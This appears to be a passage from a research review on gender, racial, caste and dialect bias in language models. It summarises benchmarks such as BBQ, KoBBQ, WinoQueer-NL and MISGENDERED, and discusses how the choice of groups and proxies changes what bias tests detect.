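| Model | he | she | they | Neopronouns (average of eight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
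| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |

Qwen-Turbo scored the same on *he* and *she* but 24 points lower on *they* and 27 points lower on neopronouns, a gap that a test with only *he* and *she* would miss. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet have no such gap, and Claude did worst on *he*. This is a big improvement on 2023. Searches found no comparable results for the leading models of late 2026, which may do better still.

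The low scores in DeepSeek-V3's row probably have little to do with gender. The model got *he* right only 21% of the time even though the prompt had just stated that the person uses *he*, so the errors most likely come from a misinterpretation of the task. When the prompt included solved examples, the model scored 77.9% on *he* and 99.7% on *they*. Some of the stronger models' errors may not be misgendering either. GPT-4o was weakest on reflexive forms such as "themself" (90.4%), which are grammatically awkward regardless of the person's gender.

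### Names that seem not to match

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task. The model read a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and had to choose whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. Claude chose "non-binary" for 98.7% of the sentences with neopronouns. It did much worse when *he* followed a female name, choosing "male" only 41.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

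A man with a female name might be a trans man who has kept his old name, or his parents might have given him an unusual name for a boy. In either case, a test that always pairs *he* with male names can't reveal the problem, even if it also includes *they* and *xe*. Tang and colleagues found it because they combined every kind of name with every kind of pronoun. However, they assumed in their scoring that a pronoun shows a person's gender, which isn't true of everyone.

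The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Claude 4 often "corrected" a pronoun that seemed not to match the person in the sentence, and nearly all models tended to replace neopronouns with *he* or *she*. The larger commercial models did better than old or small ones, but accuracy on neopronouns was still well below that for other pronouns. These results are less encouraging than Tang and colleagues', perhaps because their task explicitly listed each person's pronouns, which makes the right answer much easier to find.

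### German, and stories with two people

German is a stricter test because its nouns usually carry gender. A male vet is *der Tierarzt* and a female vet is *die Tierärztin*. Some writers use the gender-inclusive form *dier Tierarzt\*in*, and some non-binary people use the neopronouns *xier* or *en*. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested whether seven models of up to 70 billion parameters choose a pronoun that fits the noun.

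The models were almost perfect with *er* (he) and *sie* (she), even when the noun was the only clue. After a gender-inclusive noun, they almost never chose a neopronoun, although Mewes and colleagues accepted either *xier* or *en* as correct. When an earlier sentence had used one of these neopronouns for the person, the models could repeat it. The models did equally well with *er* and *sie*, so a comparison of women with men would have found no gap.

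Results got worse for every pronoun when Mewes and colleagues added a second person to the text. In one example, a vet who uses *sie* needs coffee, an owner who uses *xier* has just eaten a large meal, and the model must continue the sentence about the vet. The models often used the owner's pronoun for the vet. Human readers made no mistakes on a sample of 600 such texts. A test with only *er* and *sie* would have shown this failure, which also affects women and men, but not the consistently lower scores for neopronouns.

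*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions trained on worked solutions, mainly in maths, code and logic. These versions were 31% more accurate, in relative terms, on six pronoun data sets, but still did only slightly better than guessing on the hardest ones, including English stories with two people. Some of the gain came from following instructions better. The one model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved less, and got worse on MISGENDERED.

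So a model that scores well on sentences about one person may still lose track of pronouns in an email about three colleagues. Gautam tested open models from 2024 and early 2025, though, so GPT-4o and its successors might not do as badly.

### Rewriting someone else's text

People often ask chatbots to edit a text without listing the pronouns of everyone in it. To study this situation in *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in Ireland, India and the US write 640 short texts about a person with a specified name, occupation, title or family role, using *he*, *she*, *they* or no pronoun. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text twice, once as journalism and once as comedy.

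When the original used *he* or *she*, the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used *they* or no pronoun, the models commonly added a gender and followed stereotypes, so a nurse became *she* and a doctor became *he*. People described neutrally, such as a "healthcare worker", became *he* more often than *she*. In a study limited to texts with *he* and *she*, both models would have appeared to handle gender well.

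In one text, the writer refers to a Mrs Thompson as *they*. GPT-4o's version changes this to *she*, except in a quotation from a colleague, where it keeps *they*. The model could evidently preserve the pronoun, but outside the quotation it changed the pronoun to match the title *Mrs*.

The error rates for titles need careful interpretation because Kotek and colleagues' rules seem to count it as an error when a model adds *she* to a text about a "Mrs" that had no pronoun. Many readers would find that addition harmless. Changing a *they* that the writer chose is worse, because the original text already had the right pronoun.

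They also found mistakes about people other than the main character, in 2.2% of the data. A writer announced an engagement to Kelsey and looked forward to calling her "my wife". Gemini's comic version had Kelsey making "an honest man" out of the writer, whose gender the original text never mentioned. In another text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o turned Eli into a woman. Both rewrites reflect the assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman. When another writer referred to a neighbour, Mr Jackson, as *they*, Gemini read the pronoun as plural and wrote "the Jacksons".

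### Stereotypes in ratings and stories

A model can get every pronoun right and still describe people in stereotypes. Ostrow and Lopez (2025) studied this in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, using the social psychology theory that stereotypes differ mainly in how warm and how competent they make a group seem. In August 2024 they asked 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2) how society sees seven groups: women, men, non-binary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people.

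The human participants, GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 all rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. A study with two genders would have found only this familiar contrast, but the wider comparison showed that non-binary and bisexual people tended to get low ratings for both. Gemini's ratings followed a different pattern.

The ratings are weak evidence of prejudice in the models, because Ostrow and Lopez asked about society's views. If many people look down on non-binary people, a model that reports this is correct. The models' answers were also kinder than the participants'. When asked for words describing how society sees non-binary people, participants often wrote "confused" and "weird", while GPT-3.5 gave "inclusive" and "empathetic".

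Stories are better evidence, since nobody asked the models to describe prejudice. In the stories, a typical woman could heal others and a man who took up rock climbing grew stronger and more confident, but a non-binary character "often felt misunderstood" and attracted whispers and sideways glances. Gaba and colleagues found much the same in ChatGPT's stories. A writer who asks for a non-binary character and repeatedly gets hardship has a reasonable complaint, even if any one of these plots might make a decent story.

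### When training makes the gap wider

Companies train chatbots to be helpful and harmless. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training removes such patterns. They compared 16 models, which were four base models in four versions each. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Preference training teaches it to favour the answer that people preferred from a pair.

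The researchers drew 90,000 openings, covering 50 gender identities, from an existing data set called TANGO. Each model continued each opening, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", five times. A classifier then judged whether each continuation was positive, neutral or negative about the person. The table gives the share of negative continuations for trans, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities minus the share for binary identities, in percentage points.

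| Model | Base | Fine-tuning only | Preference training only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Preference training alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in the smaller Llama model and more than doubled it in the larger one. Fine-tuning followed by preference training, the usual order, widened the gap in three of the four models. Comparing women with men couldn't have revealed these changes, because both belong to the group with fewer negative continuations.

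In one example, the base version of Llama 13B continued a sentence about an "out and proud bigender person" with text describing transitioning as slow but important. The version with preference training produced a continuation in which the person was "living a lie" and afraid of being fired.

Ovalle and colleagues suggest an explanation. Preference data contain some insults and other offensive material, which the model can learn to avoid only if it is paired with a better answer. If a developer uses the same data for fine-tuning, the model learns only from the preferred answers, some of which may also contain stigmatising remarks. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

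The classifier may have mislabelled some stories. Weber and colleagues cite several studies in which software that detects toxic language reacted to words like "trans" even in neutral sentences, and a classifier for negative portrayals might do the same. It may also count a story about a hostile employer as negative although it portrays the character sympathetically. But neither problem easily explains why the gap grew with training, since the openings and the classifier stayed the same.

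In a second experiment, which didn't need the classifier, Ovalle and colleagues used 15,600 pairs of offensive sentences, such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and the same claim about people with a binary gender identity. For each sentence they calculated log(*p*₁/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the sentence's probability before preference training and *p*₁ its probability afterwards. If training doubles the probability of the sentence about trans people and leaves the other unchanged, the two values are 0.69 and 0, so training has favoured the first sentence.

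If training were neutral between the groups, it would favour the sentence about gender-diverse people in about half the pairs. The actual share ranged from 51% to 92%, and was clearly above half in seven of eight models. This share measures only the direction of the change, so a model might still be extremely unlikely to write either sentence. The Llama and Pythia models are also small and now old, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can widen such a gap, but not whether it does so in current commercial chatbots.

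### A neutral average in Dutch

In *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) used a similar set of sentence pairs in Dutch. They translated 171 stereotypes from an English benchmark, asked 43 queer Dutch speakers which ones they recognised, kept 145 and added 22 from the participants' own experience. In each of the 42,906 pairs, one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ group and the other applies it to heterosexual or cisgender (not trans) people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the sentence about the LGBTQ+ group as more likely, so 50 means no overall preference.

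The average over 13 models was 50.5, which looks like perfect balance. The scores for separate groups were nowhere near it.

| Group | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binary | 79.0 | 37.8 | 98.3 |
| Transgender | 74.0 | 23.5 | 96.8 |
| Bisexual | 59.2 | 42.8 | 79.1 |
| Lesbian | 54.6 | 28.6 | 77.7 |
| Queer | 40.4 | 12.2 | 65.2 |
| Gay | 37.0 | 5.9 | 66.0 |

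A test of women and men would have missed these differences, and so would a test that put all LGBTQ+ people in one category. High scores for some groups and low scores for others cancelled out.

Still, the table doesn't prove that the models are most prejudiced against non-binary and trans people. Beuk and Spanakis compared these two groups with "cis" people, but compared the sexual orientations with "hetero" people. "Cis" is a much rarer word, so a model may give a sentence about cis people a low probability whatever the sentence claims. Beuk and Spanakis warn that such differences between words can affect the score. Word choice may not be the whole explanation, though, because asexual people had the highest average in the English benchmark even though their counterpart was "straight".

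They also had queer Dutch speakers rate how offensive each stereotype is. The ratings were almost unrelated to the models' preferences. A model gets the same score for strongly favouring a mild stereotype as for strongly favouring a vicious one.

### Medical appointments

Some researchers ask models to make a decision rather than complete a sentence. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. They first asked each model to match positive and negative words with either "cisgender" or "transgender". To calculate the bias score, they added the share of words matched with "transgender" that were negative to the share of words matched with "cisgender" that were positive, then subtracted 1. If a model matches four negative words and one positive word with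 "transgender", and does the reverse for "cisgender", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

A score of zero means no bias, and most scores in both languages were above zero, especially for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. But the same models showed no bias when Hirsch and colleagues asked them about it directly.

In the second experiment, each model acted as a scheduler and had to give one free appointment to one of two invented patients, one cisgender and one trans. Hirsch and colleagues presented each of 100 pairs in both orders, so that a preference for the patient listed first wouldn't affect the result. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave the trans patient more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexual health tests and mental health care. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations.

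An average over all the specialties could make these models look fair, because the tendencies in mental health and gynaecology are opposite. It is not obvious which is worse. A trans patient who gets a mental health appointment first benefits, even if the reason was an assumption that trans people are unwell, while a trans man who waits longer for a gynaecologist than a woman with the same need is worse off. The gynaecology comparison is only fair when both patients have the relevant organs. In one case, Llama 3 70B's answer relied on the wrong assumption that a trans patient's previous treatment had removed the need for a scan.

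The preferences shrank but didn't disappear when Hirsch and colleagues gave both patients equally urgent symptoms. Real schedulers usually know why someone wants an appointment, so the version with symptoms is the better guide to practice.

### Job applicants who use *they*

Results for job applicants are less clear. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés. In one version, each résumé carried one of 25 gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". Another version used typical women's and men's names without pronouns. The models decided whether to hire the applicant, rated their qualifications from 1 to 10 and proposed a salary.

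Women were 14% more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job, and also got higher ratings. Most of the models nevertheless offered them less money, although the overall pay gap was under three cents in the dollar. A test limited to women and men could have found these differences, but would have missed the results for applicants with "(they/them)". These applicants generally got the highest ratings for qualifications but had no consistent advantage or disadvantage in hiring. Llama 2 7B and Mistral offered them less money than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered them more.

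This doesn't fit the idea that models treat people worse the further they are from the male norm. It also doesn't show that the models treat non-binary applicants fairly, and Gerszberg and colleagues suspect the models may not have understood the pronouns.

Most recruiters who see "Taylor Reed (they/them)" would guess that Taylor is non-binary. A language model might treat the pronouns as a sign that Taylor's gender is unknown, or ignore them. If it ignores them, equal results only show that the model gave the same answer to the same résumé.

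The higher ratings suggest that the bracket had some effect, but they don't show what that effect was. A fourth version with the neutral name and no pronoun would have helped separate the effect of *they* from the effect of listing any pronouns. Researchers could also ask the model afterwards what it inferred about Taylor's gender, or mention that Taylor belongs to a network for non-binary engineers, which is much harder to misread. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well understand the bracket.

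### The language of gender-queer writers

A system can also treat people unfairly because of how they write. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them and use it with pride or affection, as many people have done with "queer". Software for detecting harmful posts may classify these uses as insults. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on posts containing reclaimed slurs. The paper uses "gender-queer" for anyone whose gender falls outside social norms, including trans and non-binary people.

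Dorn and colleagues made 109 templates from tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then put different slurs into each one. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it would be if the author didn't. For example, "I wish I had another queer coworker" could mean something different coming from a hostile colleague than from a lonely queer employee.

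The models did worst on posts that showed signs of coming from a member of the group, which are the posts least likely to be harmful. Their F1 score on these posts was at most 0.24, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flags. Telling the models who had written a post and asking them to reason step by step brought only limited improvement.

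An F1 score depends heavily on how rare harmful posts are, so a score of 0.24 can be less bad than it sounds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and a model flags all 50 along with 320 harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.24, although it leaves two thirds of the harmless posts unflagged. Dorn and colleagues chose their tweets partly because an existing toxicity detector had rated them highly toxic, so these are hard cases, and the error rate on ordinary posts by gender-queer writers is probably lower.

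The bias is still a serious problem for anyone whose posts disappear. A test that only swapped "he," "she" and "they" in the same sentences couldn't have found it. Dorn and colleagues needed examples of how gender-queer people write, and readers who could tell affection from abuse.

### From test scores to actual users

Even when researchers test only pronouns, the result depends on their method. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared two common methods on the same material. One gives the model versions of a sentence with different pronouns and checks which version the model assigns the highest probability. The other lets the model write freely and checks the first pronoun it uses. Across six open models and three data sets, the methods gave different results for 20.2% of items, and for 24.2% of those with *xe*.

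On MISGENDERED, the correlation between the two methods' results ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Correlations tend to be low when a model passes nearly every item, but success with one method was still a very poor predictor of success with the other. Free writing is closer to what chatbot users see.

Subramonian and colleagues also read 2,400 of the models' texts themselves. Some texts avoided pronouns, some commented on the person's pronouns, and some added gendered words that the prompt didn't call for. An automatic check of the first pronoun misses all three. Deciding whether such texts misgender someone takes judgement, because a word like "actress" may offend one person who uses *they* and suit another.

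The number of errors a person sees depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. If a chatbot gets 2% of pronouns wrong, and the errors are independent, a text with 50 pronouns has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. A user may correct the error in a draft before anyone else reads it, but nobody would correct it in a letter that a hospital sends automatically.

None of these experiments followed people who use the systems in their own lives. Weber and colleagues found that research on language technology and queer people rarely involves queer people. They mention a few studies of chatbots for mental health and emotional support, which report benefits for queer users but also generic advice that suits people outside the US badly. A pronoun test would not detect the benefits or the poor advice. To measure harm, researchers would have to ask users how often a system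 misgenders or stereotypes them and how this affects them.

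## What tests find when they go beyond a few US racial groups

Researchers can add a third gender to many tests by adding a pronoun. Adding racial groups is harder because no pronoun signals race, and the groups that matter in one country may mean little in another. Much of the evidence on whether the usual US list is enough comes from BBQ, a question-answering test that researchers have rebuilt for South Korea, India, Bangladesh and several other places. The newest results mostly concern caste, which no US racial list includes.

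### How BBQ chooses its groups

*BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), takes most of its nine categories, including race, from the characteristics that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lists as protected. Each of its 325 templates is about a stereotype documented in a study, news story, Wikipedia page or personal blog. A group can therefore be the target of an item only if somebody has documented a stereotype about it, which probably favours large and much-discussed groups.

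In one item, two people start new jobs and must fill in tax forms. One is Hispanic and the other is, for example, White or Arab. The model is asked "Who is an undocumented immigrant?" and can name either person or answer "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't include that information, but a longer version of the item does. Each item also has a companion question about the opposite trait, which helps researchers distinguish a stereotype from a general tendency to pick one label.

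The bias score for the short version is

(1 − *a*) × (2*b* − 1),

where *a* is the share of "unknown" answers and *b* is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" to 40 of 100 questions, and 45 of its other 60 answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A score of 0 means no consistent lean, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time.

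Parrish and colleagues designed the test only for English-speaking US settings. They warned that a good score is not evidence that a model would look unbiased in another culture.

### What changed in other countries

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) adapted the test for South Korea in *KoBBQ*. In the item about tax forms, they kept the scene and the stereotype but replaced the Hispanic worker. They asked 100 South Koreans which groups their society links to the stereotype, and used the answers to choose both the stereotyped groups and the comparison groups, which now include Japanese and North American workers.

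Of the 50 sorted templates on race, ethnicity or nationality, 17 were dropped and the other 33 were given new groups. By contrast, all 25 gender templates in the finished test needed only a careful translation.

Three later adaptations also dropped the US racial groups. *BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) covers India in eight languages, *PakBBQ* (2025) covers Pakistan, and *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) covers Bangladesh.

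| Adaptation | What happened to race | Some of the categories it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea (Jin and colleagues) | Merged with nationality, with new groups | Region of origin, education, family structure, political orientation |
| India (Tomar and colleagues) | Dropped | Caste, region, region combined with gender |
| Pakistan (*PakBBQ*) | Not among its eight categories | Region, formality of language |
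| Bangladesh (Gomes and colleagues) | Dropped | Regional origin, marital status, education, mental health |

US gender categories didn't transfer completely either. Gomes and colleagues removed the templates about trans people because the US distinction between cisgender and transgender doesn't fully capture the identity of *hijra*, a distinct gender community in Bangladesh.

Other adaptations changed less. A Basque version added no categories, according to *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025). *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) limits the Philippine version to gender and sexual orientation, on the grounds that US colonial rule left the two countries with comparable attitudes on both. Even if that is right, the Philippine test does not measure ethnic or regional prejudice.

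Models often show more bias on local test items. Sarvam, an Indian model, had a bias score near zero on the short items in BBQ but showed bias on the Indian version. Tomar and colleagues suspect that Sarvam was trained on BBQ. On a Bangladeshi test in English, Qwen3-8B scored 0.11 on items adapted from BBQ and 0.29 on items that Gomes and colleagues wrote from scratch. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the choice of groups, because the topics and wording also changed.

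Jin and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They ran the same templates in their own Korean version and in a machine translation of BBQ that kept the US groups. On templates with new groups, GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.08 in the Korean version and 0.03 in the machine translation. But on templates whose groups were unchanged, the scores were 0.18 and 0.12, so a better translation alone can raise the score by at least as much. GPT-4 scored slightly lower with the new groups. The adaptations clearly show that US racial groups don't fit other countries, but they are weaker evidence that replacing the groups uncovers more bias.

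### Caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, found mainly in South Asia. The Indian government sorts thousands of castes and communities into a few legal categories. Scheduled Castes include Dalits, Scheduled Tribes are communities outside the caste system, and Other Backward Classes are middle castes that remain disadvantaged. These three categories make up about 64% of the population, and everyone else belongs to the General castes.

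For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers looked up each caste in government records and compared the mix of castes in the stories with the mix in each state's population.

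When every prompt started a new conversation, General castes were heavily overrepresented. The excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh in birth stories, and from 23 in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh in stories about deaths. Seth and colleagues then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This brought the caste mix close to the population's in some cases and overshot in others, but General castes were still heavily overrepresented in Uttar Pradesh.

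The wedding stories had the opposite problem. They included far more marriages between caste groups than occur in those states. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model picked each partner's caste independently. If three groups make up 30%, 50% and 20% of a population, random pairing produces mixed couples 62% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8). Families in India often oppose such marriages. The model seems to have put different caste labels into a stock plot without representing how caste affects a wedding.

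A user who asks GPT-4 Turbo for a hundred stories about Indian families and gets mostly characters from dominant castes is seeing a form of erasure, even though fiction doesn't have to match a census and the model is old. A test comparing only Black and White people would have missed this. So would a test that added Asian and Hispanic people, because nearly all the characters would count as Asian.

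A newer experiment, *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), tested models' judgements about people by replacing the group labels in BBQ and its Indian version with indirect cues. For example, Person A might wear a *janeu*, a sacred thread that signals that the person is a Brahmin. Of the 11 models tested, eight were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The table shows their average bias scores when the text didn't contain the answer.

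| Category | Average bias score with indirect cues |
| --- | --- |
| Caste | 0.60 |
| Social class | 0.43 |
| Age | 0.30 |
| Region | 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.11 |

Vedula and colleagues rank gender lowest overall, although three of the eight models scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on it. Among the commercial models, which were tested on a much smaller set of questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15.

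Caste bias was also the hardest to remove. When the prompt asked for fair answers and included five solved examples, the average caste score in the open-weight models fell to 0.23, while every other category fell below 0.06. Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.56 on caste.

Part of the gap between caste and the other categories may come from the questions, since the caste items came from the Indian benchmark and the rest from BBQ, which has been public since 2021. Only ten people in India checked the caste cues. These weaknesses make the exact ranking uncertain, but they are not enough to explain a score of 0.60.

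Other work on caste is harder to interpret. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and underrepresented marginalised ones such as Valmikis. But one of its test sentences asks models to fill in which group formed India's nobility because of its physical power. The paper treats "Kshatriyas", the traditional warrior class, as a biased answer, although a model could give it simply because many history books do. *IndiCASA* (2025) scores text that models write freely, so they aren't restricted to a fixed list of answers.

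### Indigenous, Middle Eastern and multiracial people

The stories from Odisha show why counting how often a group appears isn't enough. Members of tribal communities make up 22% of the state's population. When asked for more varied stories about deaths, the model included more tribal characters but often called them "tribal" without naming a tribe. It also invented caste names in 18.2% of the Odisha stories, compared with 2.4% of those from Uttar Pradesh. A reader from one of these communities might find little that was true in the stories, even though a count of characters would show progress.

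The Bangladeshi benchmark includes Indigenous people in its "regional origin" category. Gomes and colleagues tested four models in September and October 2026. The table gives stereotyped answers minus counter-stereotyped ones, as a share of all questions whose text didn't determine the answer.

| Model | English | Bangla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.49 | 0.35 |
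| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.26 |

A comparison of US racial groups would have missed all of this, but the scores aren't specific to Indigenous people. The category also includes Rohingya refugees, Biharis, tea-garden workers, people who live on river islands, and residents of particular districts. Gomes and colleagues published the models' outputs, so other researchers could calculate separate scores for each group, but those scores would be imprecise because the 80 templates are spread over at least six groups.

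The zero for Qwen3-4B in Bangla isn't reassuring either. Across all categories, the model answered "unknown" to only 7% of the Bangla questions where that was the correct answer. It guessed on the rest, and its guesses about regional origin happened not to favour the stereotype.

Both studies concern South Asia, so they provide little evidence about how a chatbot would treat a Navajo job applicant. A researcher could test that with BBQ's format, which needs only a group label and a documented stereotype.

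US data have often counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, and Mickel points out that nobody can then check whether a model works badly for them. BBQ treats them as a separate group, so a researcher who uses it can get a result that a comparison of Black, White, Asian and Hispanic people would miss.

But even researchers trying to improve these tests can leave out Middle Eastern people. Vedula and colleagues looked for cues by asking people which group they associated with sentences such as "Person A has a beard". Their list of regions didn't include the Middle East, and when someone gave that answer, the researchers recorded it as "neutral", the label for sentences that suggested no particular group. The procedure therefore couldn't produce a cue for Middle Eastern people, no matter how many participants agreed on one.

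Multiracial people are harder to fit into BBQ's design, which usually gives each person one racial label or a name typical of one group. A researcher could write "a man who is Black and Korean" and check whether the model's answers about him match its answers about a Black man or a Korean man, or differ from both.

### Differences inside a broad label

The "Asian" category in a bias test may be much narrower than the word suggests. For BBQ, Parrish and colleagues combined English first names with East Asian surnames, as in "Jenny Wang". They excluded common South Asian surnames such as Patel because Indian Americans are less likely to have English first names. This makes the names more realistic, but a score for them doesn't measure bias against people with names like Priya Patel.

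Treating Asian people as one group can hide inequality. Mickel cites research in which Americans of Chinese descent had a longer life expectancy than those of South Indian descent. Gautam and colleagues reviewed name-guessing software that did far worse on Filipino people than on Chinese or Korean people. A single error rate for "Asian" people would depend mostly on how many people from each group were in the sample.

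The caste results are stronger evidence about language models. They show large differences between people who would all be labeled "Asian" in a US study, many of whom would be labeled "Indian" in a more detailed one. Caste also matters outside India. Seth and colleagues mention a discrimination case that a California state agency brought against the technology company Cisco.

"Hispanic" can include people of any race. Mickel notes that darker-skinned Latinos in the US face anti-Black discrimination, including from other Latinos. Ghosh and Wilson found that papers on bias frequently equate race with ethnicity. An audit that compares "Maria Garcia" with "Emily Baker" can't show whether a model treats Black and White Latinas differently. Comparing explicit descriptions, such as "a Black woman from the Dominican Republic" and "a White woman from Argentina", could provide a first test, although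 these also differ by country.

Even near-synonyms can give different results. UnifiedQA, one of the older models that Parrish and colleagues tested, didn't respond identically to "Black" and "African American". A result found with one term for a group may therefore not apply to the other.

### Why names are a weak proxy for many groups

Names work best as signals for groups whose names are common and distinctive. For BBQ, Parrish and colleagues chose surnames whose bearers are White at least 91% of the time, and Hispanic surnames with a rate of at least 93%. They accepted 42% for Black surnames because many Black and White Americans share surnames. The first names they chose are more strongly associated with the group, but a surname alone is a much weaker signal for Black applicants than for Hispanic ones.

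They found no reliable public list of Middle Eastern names, partly because the census had counted people with these names as White. They made their own list from notable people on Wikipedia, who are not a random sample, and kept a surname only if at least 80% of those who had it came from the region or had family from there.

For some groups, no list of names would solve the problem. Many Native Americans have ordinary English names, and a woman named "Emily Chen" may have one Chinese parent or two, or may have taken her husband's surname.

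Names also signal several things at once, and these vary by place and time. Vedula and colleagues note that the name Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Field and colleagues report that Black and White American children didn't have distinctly different names before the 1970s, so a list based on younger people's names will work badly for older people.

In India, however, surnames often indicate caste, so they can be a good proxy for it. Tomar and colleagues used the surnames Agarwal and Goyal to represent the Baniya, a trading caste. In four categories, including caste and religion, they compared test items that used names with items that stated the group. The patterns of bias were broadly similar, though three of the five models showed more religious bias with names. US auditors might use "Agarwal" only to signal "Asian" and not notice that it also signals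 a caste.

### Dialect, and bias against a group already on the list

Adding groups to a test can't fix it if its proxy fails to reveal the bias. The best-known example is African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Field and colleagues cite early studies in which software analysed its grammar poorly and was more likely to label tweets written in it as offensive. An early GPT model also continued such text more negatively than text in standard English.

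Hofmann and colleagues examined these concerns in newer models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about each text's writer. The models described speakers of African American English more negatively and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases, the models chose conviction and the death penalty more often for these speakers. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the models' descriptions were much more positive.

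A researcher who used only the label "Black" could have concluded that the models had few negative stereotypes. A longer list of groups would not have prevented this mistake, because Black people were already in the comparison.

The newer experiment by Tonneau and colleagues tested advice to users, not judgements of character, so it isn't a replication. But its results for dialect didn't match those for other signals of race, which shows that the choice of proxy still matters in models as recent as GPT-5.2.

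Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race too. Many Black Americans don't write in African American English, and some people who do aren't Black. A model may also give a worse answer because it misinterprets the grammar, which harms the speaker but needs a different fix than prejudice does. Dialect tests are most useful for measuring how a system treats people who write in that dialect.

Vedula and colleagues found a similar pattern with religion. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a question when it mentioned someone who was "Muslim" or named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the text described someone who prays five times a day. Developers may have taught models to be careful with labels and familiar names but not with other signs of identity.

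### More groups or better proxies

The eight open-weight models looked nearly unbiased on social class and age when tested with explicit labels, but not when tested with indirect cues. With indirect cues, the average bias score rose from 0.03 to 0.43 for social class and from 0.03 to 0.30 for age. Both categories have been in BBQ since 2021, so finding this bias required a better proxy rather than a new category.

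Adding caste as a simple label was enough to show a serious bias that no comparison of US racial groups could detect. Three of the models scored between 0.39 and 0.48 even when the text stated the caste outright, and indirect cues gave higher scores.

Labels take almost no work to add, so it makes sense to start with them when a group has never been tested. If the model does badly, researchers have found a problem. If it does well, they have learned much less, and they should try names, dialect or descriptions of everyday life before concluding that the model is fair to the group.

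Indirect cues have a weakness too. A reader who is told that Person A prays five times a day, and is then asked which of two people did something wrong, may assume that the detail is a clue. To check this, Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as who has a blue pen. The open-weight models gave the correct answer at least 93% of the time. This rules out a simple habit of guessing, but a pen is easier to dismiss as irrelevant than a religious practice.

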